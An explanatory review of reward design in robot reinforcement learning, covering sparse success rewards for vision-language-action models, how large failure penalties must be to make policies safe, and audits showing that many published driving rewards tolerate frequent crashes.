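Many recent robot policies already have some skill when reinforcement learning begins. A *vision-language-action model* is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. Developers first train it to imitate recorded demonstrations, and can then fine-tune it by letting it attempt a task and giving it a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

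Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, do this by comparing attempts with one another. The model tries the same starting situation eight times, and the algorithm makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every attempt is exactly average and the group teaches nothing. When each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a useful group is

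$$1-p^8-(1-p)^8.$$

When the success rate $p$ is 0.01%, about one group in 1,250 is useful. This rises to nearly half at 7% and more than nine in ten at 28%. Imitation helps because it raises $p$ before training with the sparse reward begins.

*SimpleVLA-RL* tests this on five simulated tasks, using the same base model with different numbers of demonstrations per task.

| Demonstrations per task | Success before reinforcement learning | Success after |
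|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 7.3% | 25.4% |
| 1,000 | 28.2% | 50.4% |

The model with no demonstrations of these tasks never succeeded and so never improved, even though it had been extensively pretrained on other robot data. More demonstrations led to a better final policy on all five tasks, but on three of them the model with 100 demonstrations improved by more percentage points than the model with 1,000.

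Fine-tuning on success alone can work well even when a model rarely succeeds at first. Tan, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained a small model on 50 demonstrations of a task in one simulated scene and then on a single demonstration in a different scene. In the most striking case, this fine-tuning raised the model's success rate in the new scene from 3.5% to 97.2%. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, by contrast, success on one task rose only from 1.2% to 4.3%. Tan and colleagues' model had already learned the same task elsewhere, so it probably had most of the skill and only needed to adapt it.

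Fine-tuning on success also works on physical robots. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence in which a person labels each attempt a success or a failure. A large pretrained model, which stays fixed, proposes a short sequence of movements, and a much smaller network learns to adjust it. The smaller network's training objective discourages large adjustments, so the robot explores close to movements that already nearly work. This probably also protects the hardware from some wild movements. On a difficult screw-insertion task, the success rate rose from 20% to 65% within a few hours of practice.

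### What a success label leaves unmeasured

A success label does not record how long the robot took. *PolicyTrim* (2026) and *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) both note that it does not favor quick completions over slow ones. This is true when every success counts as exactly 1. Xu and colleagues instead discount later rewards, so a quicker success is worth more, and their robots became up to three times faster on the hardest parts of the tasks. Discounting does not similarly favor successes that involve less force, spilling or damage.

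The label also doesn't record how the robot completed the task. In one *SimpleVLA-RL* task, a robot had to move a can next to a pot. Every demonstration showed it lifting the can, but after reinforcement learning the robot pushed the can instead. The researchers present this as a benefit of sparse rewards, and it is one when the can is closed and the table is clear. With a full cup or a crowded table, pushing could spill or break something and still earn a reward of 1.

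*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured what such labels miss. It recorded policies performing standard simulated tasks and checked each run against limits including 200 newtons of contact force, 5 millimetres of movement by an object the robot should have left alone, and 15 degrees of tilt for a carried object. Each limit applied only where it made sense, so a robot could tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

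On a set of tabletop tasks, a model fine-tuned with the method of Tan and colleagues succeeded in 97.1% of runs, but in 20.0% of all runs it succeeded and also broke a limit. For a similar model trained only by imitation, the figures were 97.8% and 18.1%. With 800 runs per model, a two-point gap could easily be due to chance, so this comparison gives no good evidence that fine-tuning on success made the robot rougher, and no sign that it made the robot gentler.

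Some of these violations may be unavoidable, or the limits may be too strict. In one kitchen task, every successful run by every policy broke at least one limit. Simulated contact forces are also imprecise. But in a small test on a physical arm, Fan and colleagues judged 4 of 26 successful runs unsafe.

Training for success can reduce harm indirectly, because failed attempts tend to be more dangerous. Fan and colleagues analysed 18,000 runs and found that 58% of failed runs broke a limit, compared with 22% of successful ones. *SafeManip* (2026), another benchmark, also found more violations in failed runs, even after allowing for how often a risky situation arose. But this benefit disappears as the success rate approaches 100%. The fine-tuned tabletop model broke a limit in 21.8% of its runs, but only 1.8% of its runs both failed and broke a limit. Further training on success alone could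 remove almost no more unsafe failures, so making the robot much safer would require some measure of damage in the training objective.

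## How large a penalty for failure has to be

The simplest way to account for damage in the training objective is to subtract a fixed penalty for each failure, the size of which the designer has to choose. If the penalty is too small, the best policy will still produce failures that the designer wanted to rule out, and if it is too large, the robot may never learn the task.

### Two routes past a drop

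Suppose a robot has to reach a goal on the far side of a drop. It loses 1 point per step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. A short route along the edge takes 10 steps, and even a skilled robot falls on 1% of attempts. A long route takes 20 steps and stays well away from the edge, so a skilled robot never falls. A robot that stands still until time runs out after 50 steps gets a return of −50. Rewards are not discounted, and any fall happens on the last step of the route.

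If $P$ is the penalty for a fall, a skilled robot's average returns are

$$\text{short: } 0.99\times100-10-0.01P=89-0.01P,\qquad \text{long: } 100-20=80.$$

The long route is better only if $P$ exceeds 900, nine times the reward for reaching the goal. The detour takes 10 extra steps and avoids a 1% risk of falling, so it is worthwhile only if a fall loses the robot more than 10/0.01 = 1,000 points in total, and missing the goal already accounts for 100 of them. The safer the short route is, the larger the penalty needed to keep the robot off it. If the fall risk were 0.1%, the penalty would have to exceed 9,900, while at 10% any penalty would be enough.

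A robot that is early in training and falls half the time on either route gets an average reward of $40-0.5P$ on the short route and $30-0.5P$ on the long one, where $P$ is the penalty for a fall. Once $P$ exceeds 180, it gets a higher reward by standing still than by taking either route.

| Penalty | Skilled, short route | Skilled, long route | Beginner, short route | Beginner, long route | Standing still |
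|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88 | 80 | −10 | −20 | −50 |
| 500 | 84 | 80 | −210 | −220 | −50 |
| 1,000 | 79 | 80 | −460 | −470 | −50 |
| 10,000 | −11 | 80 | −4,960 | −4,970 | −50 |

No fixed penalty suits both robots, because any penalty large enough to make the skilled robot take the longer route also makes standing still the beginner's best option.

### A wrong reward, or a reward that training cannot optimise

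A penalty of 100 is too small for a designer who wants no falls. The policy that earns the most reward still takes the short route, and more training or a better algorithm will only make the robot more likely to learn that policy.

With a penalty of 1,000, the reward is sound, because the best policy takes the long route. But an untrained robot loses hundreds of points whenever it sets out, so standing still is a local optimum. With a penalty of 500, the robot will probably learn to stand still, and if it gets past that, it will learn to take the short route.

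These failures can be hard to tell apart, but a designer who has an example of the desired behaviour, perhaps from a demonstration, can compare its score under the training reward with the trained robot's score. With a penalty of 1,000, the long route scores 80 and the motionless robot scores −50, so the problem is in the training. With a penalty of 100, the long route scores 80 and the trained robot scores 88, so the problem is in the reward. The difference matters because a larger penalty corrects a reward that punishes failure too little, but makes it harder for an untrained robot to start learning.

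How good does the robot have to be before the reward encourages it to move? If it falls on the long route with probability $f$, setting out beats standing still when

$$f<\frac{130}{100+P}.$$

This is about 12% for a penalty of 1,000, 1.3% for 10,000 and 0.13% for 100,000. A designer who wants a very large penalty therefore needs a robot that already hardly ever falls when training with that penalty begins. To get one, the designer can start from a pretrained policy or use a reward curriculum that adds the penalty late.

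A constraint can cause the same paralysis. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes tests of constrained policy optimization (CPO). As the researchers lowered the cost limit, the agent failed less often and became more cautious. At a limit of 0.01, it learned nothing about the task and ended up not moving. The researchers think it overfitted to the heavy penalties it received early in training. They also tried resetting a different learner to make it explore again, but this caused significantly more failures during training.

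### When a finite penalty is enough

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) asked when a penalty makes the best policy safe without making it worse at the task than other safe policies. They start from the fact that failure can become unavoidable before it happens. For example, no action can save a robot that has just driven off a shelf, even though it has not hit the ground yet. The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever, which here includes the edge of the shelf but not the air beside it.

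Their theorem assumes that the dynamics are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that a robot outside the kernel fails within some fixed time. Under these assumptions, any penalty above a certain finite size ensures that every optimal policy avoids failure whenever possible and earns as much as any safe policy could.

The size of the penalty doesn't affect the return of a policy that never fails. A policy that leaves the kernel must incur the penalty within the fixed time, so its return keeps falling as the penalty grows. Once the penalty is large enough, every failing policy has a lower return than the best safe one. Raising it further doesn't change how the safe policies compare, so the optimal policy stays the same.

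This threshold depends heavily on how long the fall takes. In the shelf example, the robot loses 1 point per second on the shelf, loses nothing once it reaches the far end, and (in a deliberately bad reward) gains 1 point per second while falling. If the shelf is 1 metre long and the robot drives at 0.2 metres per second, it loses 5 points driving from the edge to the far end. Without discounting, a one-second fall earns 1 point, so the penalty has to exceed 6 points to make falling worse than driving. For a five-second fall, it has to exceed 10.

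If each second of delay shrinks a reward to about 37% of its value, the formula that Massiani and colleagues derive gives a threshold of 4.4 for the one-second fall and 295 for the five-second fall. In the longer fall, the penalty arrives so late that it counts for only 0.7% of its size when the robot decides whether to drive off. They therefore advise penalising the earliest event that makes failure certain, which here is leaving the shelf rather than hitting the ground.

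Shaping terms can raise the threshold too. In another of their examples, a simulated satellite has to stay 10 units from a planet, and fails if it comes within 1 unit or drifts beyond 15. With a sparse reward of 1 for resting at the target and 0 otherwise, any penalty above zero was enough. A second reward, given for being near the right distance at any speed, also rewarded satellites moving too fast to be saved, so the penalty had to be 111. A third, which penalized high speed and thruster use, needed a penalty of 136 because a satellite might have to lose reward to stay safe. The discount factor of 0.6 per step makes these numbers larger than they would be for a more far-sighted learner, but it was the same for all three rewards.

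### Where larger penalties do harm

The theorem concerns the best policy, and Massiani and colleagues warn that an arbitrarily large penalty may cause poor exploration or numerical problems. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice.

They also note that their analysis does not hold for neural networks, whose estimates for safe and doomed states are not independent. A network that learns a value of −10,000 for one spot may also change its estimates for the safe ground next to it. In the drop example, an error of 1% of that value would be 100 points, while the skilled robot's two routes differ by only 9 points before any penalty.

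Massiani and colleagues also assume deterministic dynamics. They expect their result to extend to random disturbances as long as the robot can still guarantee that it won't fail, as it can on the long route. If the long route also had a 0.1% risk of a fall, its average return would be $79.9-0.001P$. It would then be the best choice for penalties between about 1,010 and 129,900, and above that even a perfectly trained robot should stand still. Too large a penalty would therefore make the best policy worse, as Massiani and colleagues expect when no behaviour is completely safe.

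A penalty is also a poor way to allow a limited amount of risk. Suppose the designer accepts one fall in 200 attempts, which would let the skilled robot take the short route half the time. The robot always takes the short route if the penalty is below 900 and never takes it if the penalty is above 900. At exactly 900, both routes are equally good, so any mixture is optimal, including always taking the short route. Massiani and colleagues show that this problem can arise whenever the permitted risk is above zero. The designer can instead set the permitted risk directly with a constraint.

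### A formula for the penalty

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derives a penalty large enough for any task with deterministic dynamics and known limits on the reward. Suppose the ordinary reward per step lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and a robot fails within $H$ steps once failure is unavoidable. After failing, it loses $C$ points at every step forever, which is equivalent to a one-off penalty of $C/(1-\gamma)$.

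The derivation compares the best that can follow an unsafe action with the worst that can follow a safe one. After an unsafe action, the robot can at most earn $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and then lose $C$ at every later step, for a return of

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^H)-C\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}.$$

After a safe action, it can stay safe forever and earn at least $r_{\min}$ per step, for a return of $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The safe action is certain to be better if

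$$r_{\min}>r_{\max}(1-\gamma^H)-C\gamma^H,$$

which rearranges to

$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^H}-r_{\max}.$$

The table gives the resulting thresholds for $\gamma=0.99$.

| $H$ | $C$, rewards from 0 to 1 | As a one-off penalty | $C$, rewards from −1 to 1 | As a one-off penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.02 | 102 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 | 1.21 | 121 |
| 50 | 0.65 | 65 | 2.31 | 231 |
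| 100 | 1.73 | 173 | 4.46 | 446 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,100 | 303 | 30,300 |

When rewards can be negative, a safe robot might lose 1 point at every step forever, for a discounted total of −100. Failing has to be worse than that, so the one-off penalty has to exceed 100 even if failure follows immediately. The discount factor matters just as much. With rewards from 0 to 1 and $H=50$, lowering $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.9 raises the required $C$ from 0.65 to 193.

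These are cautious figures, since few robots earn the maximum reward on the way to a crash or the minimum reward for staying safe. The formula still shows what drives the penalty up. A robot that makes 50 decisions per second passes through 100 steps in two seconds, so a vehicle that needs several seconds to stop may need a very large penalty.

Thomas and colleagues built the formula into an algorithm that learns a model of the robot's dynamics and uses it to predict ten steps ahead, so the robot can learn from predicted falls as well as actual ones. The algorithm recalculates $C$ during training from the highest and lowest rewards so far. They tested it on four simulated running robots, where failure meant falling over or, for a cheetah-like robot, touching the ground with its head. It matched or beat the returns of several other safety methods with a fraction of their failures. The underlying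 algorithm without a penalty learned about as quickly but failed more often.

They also set $C$ by hand to different values. Larger values led to substantially fewer failures during training, but the robot's return rose more slowly. So even penalties that should leave the best policy unchanged slowed learning.

### When outcomes are partly random

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random dynamics but leave testing it to later work. For positive penalties, their formula works only if a risky action's chance of causing an early failure, after discounting, exceeds the risk still permitted for a safe action, which never happens under their definitions. The problem goes beyond those definitions, because the penalty needed to separate two actions grows without limit as the difference in their risk shrinks, and that difference can be arbitrarily small.

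Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, deal with this by measuring how much the robot's choices affect its safety. They define the *Minmax penalty* as the smallest penalty that makes the best policy minimise the chance of failure, whatever the task reward is within a given range. Their formula for it uses two properties of the environment. The *diameter* $D$ is the longest average time that any policy takes to end an episode, counting only policies that do eventually end it. The *controllability* $K$ is the smallest difference that switching between two policies makes to the chance of ending safely, measured from the state where the switch matters most. If the highest reward is at least zero, the penalty is

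$$(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{K}.$$

For the drop example, counting only the two routes, the rewards range from −1 to 100, the diameter is 20 steps and the controllability is 0.01. The formula gives a penalty of 202,000, although anything above 900 is enough. The formula's figure is so much higher partly because it has to work for any rewards in that range, including ones that favour the short route much more strongly. With a penalty that large, setting out would be worthwhile for a beginner only if it fell on fewer than one in 1,500 attempts.

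The 2023 version also contained a theorem that any smaller penalty leads to an unsafe policy, but the drop example contradicts it. A later poster, *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024), instead gives upper and lower bounds on the Minmax penalty and states that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard. There is therefore probably no fast method that works in general.

In practice, their algorithm uses a much simpler rule. It sets the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest values that the learner has estimated so far for any state. In the drop example, a state next to the goal is worth about 100 and standing still is worth −50, so the penalty would start at around 150, well short of 900. Falls can then lower the lowest estimate, which raises the penalty. The penalty isn't guaranteed to reach the right size at the right time, but it does start small, when the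 robot is least skilled.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested a learned penalty in a small grid where a robot had to reach a goal without entering lava, and where a random action replaced the chosen one a quarter of the time. They compared it with fixed penalties between 0 and 5. Small fixed penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. When they made random actions more frequent, the learned penalty grew and the robot took longer, safer routes.

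In a harder test, a simulated robot had to drive to a goal among hazards, and any collision ended the episode. The test compared TRPO, a standard learning algorithm, with and without the learned penalty, and also included two constrained methods, one of them CPO. The learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate, but the robot also earned less reward. The ordinary reward for a collision was only −1, and the test did not include plain TRPO with a larger fixed penalty, so the result is evidence that −1 was too small, but not that a learned penalty is better than a well-chosen fixed one.

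The method applies only to failures that end the episode, and it treats all of them as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest scaling the penalty down for milder harms such as a broken vase. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version, which keeps the rule based on the highest and lowest value estimates. The rule works with any base algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

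### When the policy itself is random

Many robot learning algorithms deliberately keep the policy random by adding a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. A setting called the temperature controls the size of the bonus. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that with such a bonus, no finite penalty makes the best policy completely safe, because that policy gives every action at least a small probability, including actions that lead to failure.

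The chance that the robot takes an unsafe action depends on the gap in value between the safe and unsafe actions, divided by the temperature. To make the unsafe action a million times less likely than the safe one, the gap has to be about 14 times the temperature. A penalty that is large enough at one temperature can therefore be too small at a higher one. Engineers often remove the randomness after training, so that the robot always takes its most likely action. Massiani and colleagues prove that a finite penalty is enough to make this version safe.

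Randomness can also make a robot safer. In a grid with a cliff, the policy kept further from the edge as the temperature rose, because squares beside the cliff offer fewer safe actions and so less of the bonus. The longer detours made the robot safer against unexpected movements but slower to reach the target. Higher temperatures also helped a simulated one-legged hopping robot withstand random disturbances in a test with a penalty of 500. But the robot hopped more slowly, and training sometimes produced one that stood still and collected the reward for staying upright.

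### Tests of different penalty sizes

In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, an earlier comparison of safety methods, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) rewarded a simulated cart for keeping a pole upright and penalised it whenever the pole leaned or swung too far. They varied the size of the penalty in this simple task to show how awkward it is to balance performance and safety this way.

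Zhang and colleagues found a different kind of penalty much easier to set. Their method estimates future safety costs separately from the reward and penalises only the part above a small limit. On a task where a four-legged robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit, results were almost identical for all sufficiently large penalty weights. This is probably because an action within the limit incurs no penalty, whatever the weight. The full method, which also corrects unsafe actions before the robot takes them, balanced the pole with no violations and a return of 228. An algorithm that ignored safety had a return of 238, with violations on 13% of steps.

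A larger collision penalty does not necessarily make a robot keep its distance. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* raised the penalty from 0.2 to 5 and then 10 in a sweep from November 2026, but neither increase produced the clearance that a penalty for coming close to the obstacle had.

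## What published driving rewards say about crashing

A reward function for a self-driving car implies how many kilometres of good driving make up for one crash. Papers rarely state that number, but a reader can usually work it out. Knox and colleagues did so in their audit of driving rewards (first released in 2021, published in a journal in 2023). They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end an episode. For the other nine, they had to ask the researchers for missing details.

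Four of the audit's eight checks identify definite flaws: unsafe shaping, a preference for the worse of two drives, too much tolerance of risk, and loopholes that a trained car exploits. The other four give warnings if the reward omits an outcome that matters, if it counts the same outcome twice (as a reward that penalises both collisions and repair bills would), if the designers tuned it by trial and error, or if the paper describes it incompletely.

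Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 rewards contained shaping, and considered two more debatable. Some shaping terms rewarded the car for overtaking. Others penalised it for leaving the centre of the lane, for steering anything but straight ahead or, in one case, for having its turn signal on. They examined ten papers closely, including eight of the 13 with shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the task reward or discussed whether the shaping preserved the best policy, as potential-based shaping does. Most also judged their trained cars by measures other than return. If such a car crashes often, a reader cannot tell whether training failed to optimise the reward or the reward favoured crashing.

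### A crash halfway or a parked car

Another check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. Knox and colleagues could estimate both returns, without discounting, for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of the nine gave the crashing car the higher return. One of those seven came from a racing game, to which real-world safety standards don't apply, so the fairer count is six out of eight.

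The table shows six of the nine rewards. The parked car comes out ahead of the crash only in the last two rows.

| Task | Collision penalty | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving with turn commands | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway | 10 | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Intersection | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
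| Driving through a crowd | 2,326 | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

Three of these rewards subtract 10 points for a collision, but only the intersection reward gives a higher score for staying parked than for crashing. It gives 1 point for getting across, so the collision penalty is ten times the reward for crossing. The roundabout reward gives up to 5 points for every tenth of a second the car is moving, so a fifth of a second of driving can offset a collision.

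The penalty in the first row looks like a mistake, and it may partly reflect Knox and colleagues' reading of the damage scale as running from 0 to 1. A penalty a million times larger would hardly affect the comparison, because the crash would still return about 481.

A reward can also fail this check by penalizing waiting too heavily. In one of the seven failures, the parked car returned −3,711 because it was penalized for being below its desired speed, while the crash returned 175. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the penalties for waiting behind an obstacle could add up until a car would lose less by driving into it.

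### How many kilometres make up for a crash

Even when a reward function ranks a parked car above a crash, driving with frequent crashes may still earn a higher average return than staying parked. Knox and colleagues calculate the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same average return.

Suppose a 10 km trip pays 1 point per kilometre, a crash halfway costs $c$ points and a parked car earns nothing. A successful trip returns 10 and a crashed one returns $5-c$. If a fraction $p$ of trips succeed, driving and parking are equally good when

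$$10p+(1-p)(5-c)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{c-5}{10}.$$

The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the number of successful trips per crash. Each successful trip covers 10 km and the crashed one adds 5 km, so the distance per crash is

$$10\times\frac{c-5}{10}+5=c\ \text{kilometres}.$$

With a penalty of 50, the car therefore scores higher by driving than by staying parked as long as it crashes less than once every 50 km. The length of the trip doesn't affect this threshold, but other terms in the reward do. Adding a 10-point bonus for arriving changes the threshold to one crash every 27.5 km. Adding a 10-point penalty for staying parked instead changes it to one every 22.5 km. Terms that encourage the car to set off thus weaken the effect of the collision penalty without changing its size.

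Of the two rewards that ranked the drives correctly, the one for driving through a crowd tolerates a crash every 1.02 km and the one for intersections tolerates a crash every 0.11 km. (The audit's appendix prints a crash return of −515.71 for the crowd reward, but the terms listed under it add up to about −2,342, which also fits the published crash rate.)

Knox and colleagues compared these figures with police-reported crashes in the United States. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old, which implies that such a driver crashes about once every 2,000 km. Their estimate assumes that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37, so a sober driver of the same age would crash roughly once every 75,000 km. A reward of 1 point per kilometre would need a collision penalty of about 75,000 points to require that level of safety.

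The comparison makes the rewards look somewhat worse than they are. The human figures leave out unreported minor bumps. The crowd and intersection tasks cover only 40 and 20 metres, so a kilometre of them contains far more hazards than a kilometre of ordinary road. But the crash rates these rewards tolerate are still high when counted by attempt, at about one in 26 and one in six respectively.

### The objection that a realistic penalty keeps the car parked

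Knox and colleagues consider the objection that a car in early training crashes so often that a realistic penalty would teach it not to move. They reply that a designer can start from a policy that already drives well, or can treat a low penalty as temporary shaping. In the second approach, the designer first sets the penalty that a collision should have in the real world, then starts training with a much smaller one and raises it to the true value as the car improves. The real-world penalty defines the task throughout.

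Knox and colleagues did not test such a schedule. With a reward of 1 point per kilometre, a car would be ready for a final penalty of 75,000 only once it averaged more than 75,000 km between crashes. Simulated cars can now drive that well, at least among copies of themselves. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) gives the reported figure for a system called Gigaflow as more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car crashed or left the road. Gigaflow trained by *self-play*, in which all the cars on the road learn by driving among one another. The objection is therefore a good reason to delay a realistic penalty until later in training, but only a weak reason to rule it out.

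### Tuning rewards by trial and error

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had added up several terms and then adjusted the terms or their weights until the car learned to drive acceptably. This may explain how rewards that favour crashing over staying parked were published. The designers checked the car's behaviour with only one algorithm and one length of training, and stopped adjusting the reward when the behaviour looked right. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then usually train for longer with the final reward, under conditions in which nobody has checked it.

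Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then observed 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, 17 of them doctoral students, as each spent an hour designing a reward for a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent (the learner) has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step and can eat only when it is not thirsty. Its task is to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible.

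Participants in a study by Booth and colleagues chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A correct reward gives 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. Every available algorithm could learn from that reward, but 97% of participants added shaping. They tried an average of 4.1 different rewards. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the final rewards had a best policy that did the task properly. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did, so more than half of the participants had submitted a reward that was wrong for some layouts. This happened even though the researchers had shrunk the grid after the first 12 people struggled.

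The main cause was that people rated each state separately without considering how the rewards would add up. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stand by the water and drink forever, even though each value looks reasonable. Suppose the food is nine steps away. Even if the agent never gets thirsty on the way there, it earns 0.3 per step while walking, then 1 per step for about ten steps of eating, then −1 per step on the way back. The round trip averages about 0.13 per step, less than the 0.3 the agent earns by drinking.

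While designing their rewards, 83% of participants rated states in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. The roundabout reward has a similar flaw. A car that crashes halfway has already collected 5 points for good driving 125 times, so the 10-point crash penalty is small by comparison, even though it looks large next to a single 5-point reward.

Booth and colleagues also found that a reward that works with one learning set-up may fail with another. They tested 5,196 rewards on the grid and ranked them by how well the agent did the real task. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.07. They also compared four learning algorithms on 107 of the participants' rewards, and the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One of those rewards produced a score of 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another.

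By the measure Booth and colleagues used, 15 of 22 participants (68%) had overfitted their reward to their own set-up, meaning they had passed over a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This definition of overfitting is broad and the evidence comes from a single toy task, but it suggests that a collision penalty tuned for one algorithm may be wrong for another. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the task and once to help the algorithm learn. A designer can then tune the second version without changing how much a crash matters in the first.

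Later studies gave designers a more general way to check a reward than comparing a crash with a parked car. An expert picks the better attempt in each of several pairs, and a score from −1 to 1 measures how well the reward agrees with the expert's choices. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), 11 people chose between ready-made rewards for the same food-and-water task. When they had access to the score, their rate of picking a reward that worked rose by 41%.

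Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, then asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Landers trained on the resulting rewards touched down on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the score and 20% if not. The groups had only six and five people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Designers who saw the score adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others, so it did not save much work.

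### Driving rewards since the audit

Most driving rewards still seem to follow the pattern that Knox and colleagues criticised. Abouelazm and colleagues found in 2024 that most of the papers they reviewed added up the reward terms, often with a collision penalty set by hand. Many papers penalised a light bump as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Two penalised hard braking, which could make a car less likely to stop in an emergency. Abouelazm and colleagues found no framework for testing whether a driving reward was sound, apart from the checks by Knox and colleagues.

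*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers that use the CARLA driving simulator. It lists about 70 with a collision term, 60 with a speed term and 40 with a term for staying near the lane centre or planned path. Both reviews include papers from before the audit, so they are weak evidence about recent change. Nobody seems to have repeated the crash test on a large set of newer rewards.

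Three driving papers from 2025 reward arrival more than they penalize a collision. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, a car gains 1 point for reaching its goal, loses 0.75 for each collision and can continue after a crash, so one that crashes once and still arrives scores 0.25, more than a parked car. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* gives 100 points for arriving and subtracts 50 for a collision, so one arrival offsets two crashes if the smaller terms are left out. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* gives 25 points for arriving and subtracts 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On those two terms alone, three arrivals offset hitting five people, although a method designed for safety may also discourage collisions by means other than the reward.

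Some newer designs stop progress from offsetting a crash. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in segments of 3.2 seconds. If the car crashes or strays more than half a metre off the drivable area, a score of −5 replaces everything it earned in that segment, but it keeps its points from earlier segments.

Sisask and colleagues adapted Gigaflow's reward to train cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia. During training, each simulated car gets a randomly chosen collision penalty, so that the traffic includes careful and reckless drivers. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) does the same with a wider range of penalties. For testing, Sisask and colleagues used the largest penalty from training, about 2.4 points for a crash at 50 km/h. The car earns 0.25 points at each waypoint, and waypoints are about five seconds apart. If the smaller terms are left out, the car earns enough points in roughly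 0.7 km at that speed to offset one crash.

But Gigaflow, with a similar reward, reported millions of kilometres between incidents. The crash rate that a reward tolerates therefore poorly predicts how often a trained car will crash. The calculation only compares driving with staying parked, and a car that can drive without crashing scores higher than one that crashes, whatever the size of the penalty. If braking for a second prevents an otherwise certain crash, the car loses about 0.05 points and avoids losing 2.4.

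The size of the penalty matters when the car must choose between saving time and avoiding a small risk of a crash. By the same arithmetic, under the Tartu reward, a 1% risk of a crash at 50 km/h is worth taking if it saves more than about half a second, or somewhat longer once the reward lost after the crash is included. Such choices may be rare in a simulator where cars can nearly always see one another and stop in time, but a real car passing a row of parked vans would probably face them often.

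## City driving with one progress reward instead of many summed terms

A car learning to drive in simulated city traffic has to stay in its lane, keep to the speed limit, stop at red lights and avoid other road users. Most designers write a reward term for each of these and add them up. Jaeger and colleagues instead rewarded progress along the route, and reduced or cut off that reward when the car committed an infraction. Their system, CaRL, scored far higher than the earlier reinforcement learning systems they tested on the same routes, but it is less clear how much of the gain came from dropping the summed reward.

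### The Roach reward

The summed reward they replaced belongs to a driving policy called Roach, which *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021) describes in full. At each step, a car moving at speed $s$ receives

$$1-\frac{|s-s_{\text{desired}}|}{6}-0.5\,d-\theta-c.$$

Speeds are in metres per second, $d$ is the car's distance in metres from the centre line of its route, and $\theta$ is the angle in radians between its heading and that line. The last term, $c$, is 0.1 if the steering has changed noticeably since the previous step and 0 otherwise. If the car hits something or runs a red light or stop sign, the episode ends and the car loses another $1+s$ points. The episode also ends, and the car loses 1 point, if it strays more than 3.5 metres from its route or stands still for more than 90 seconds.

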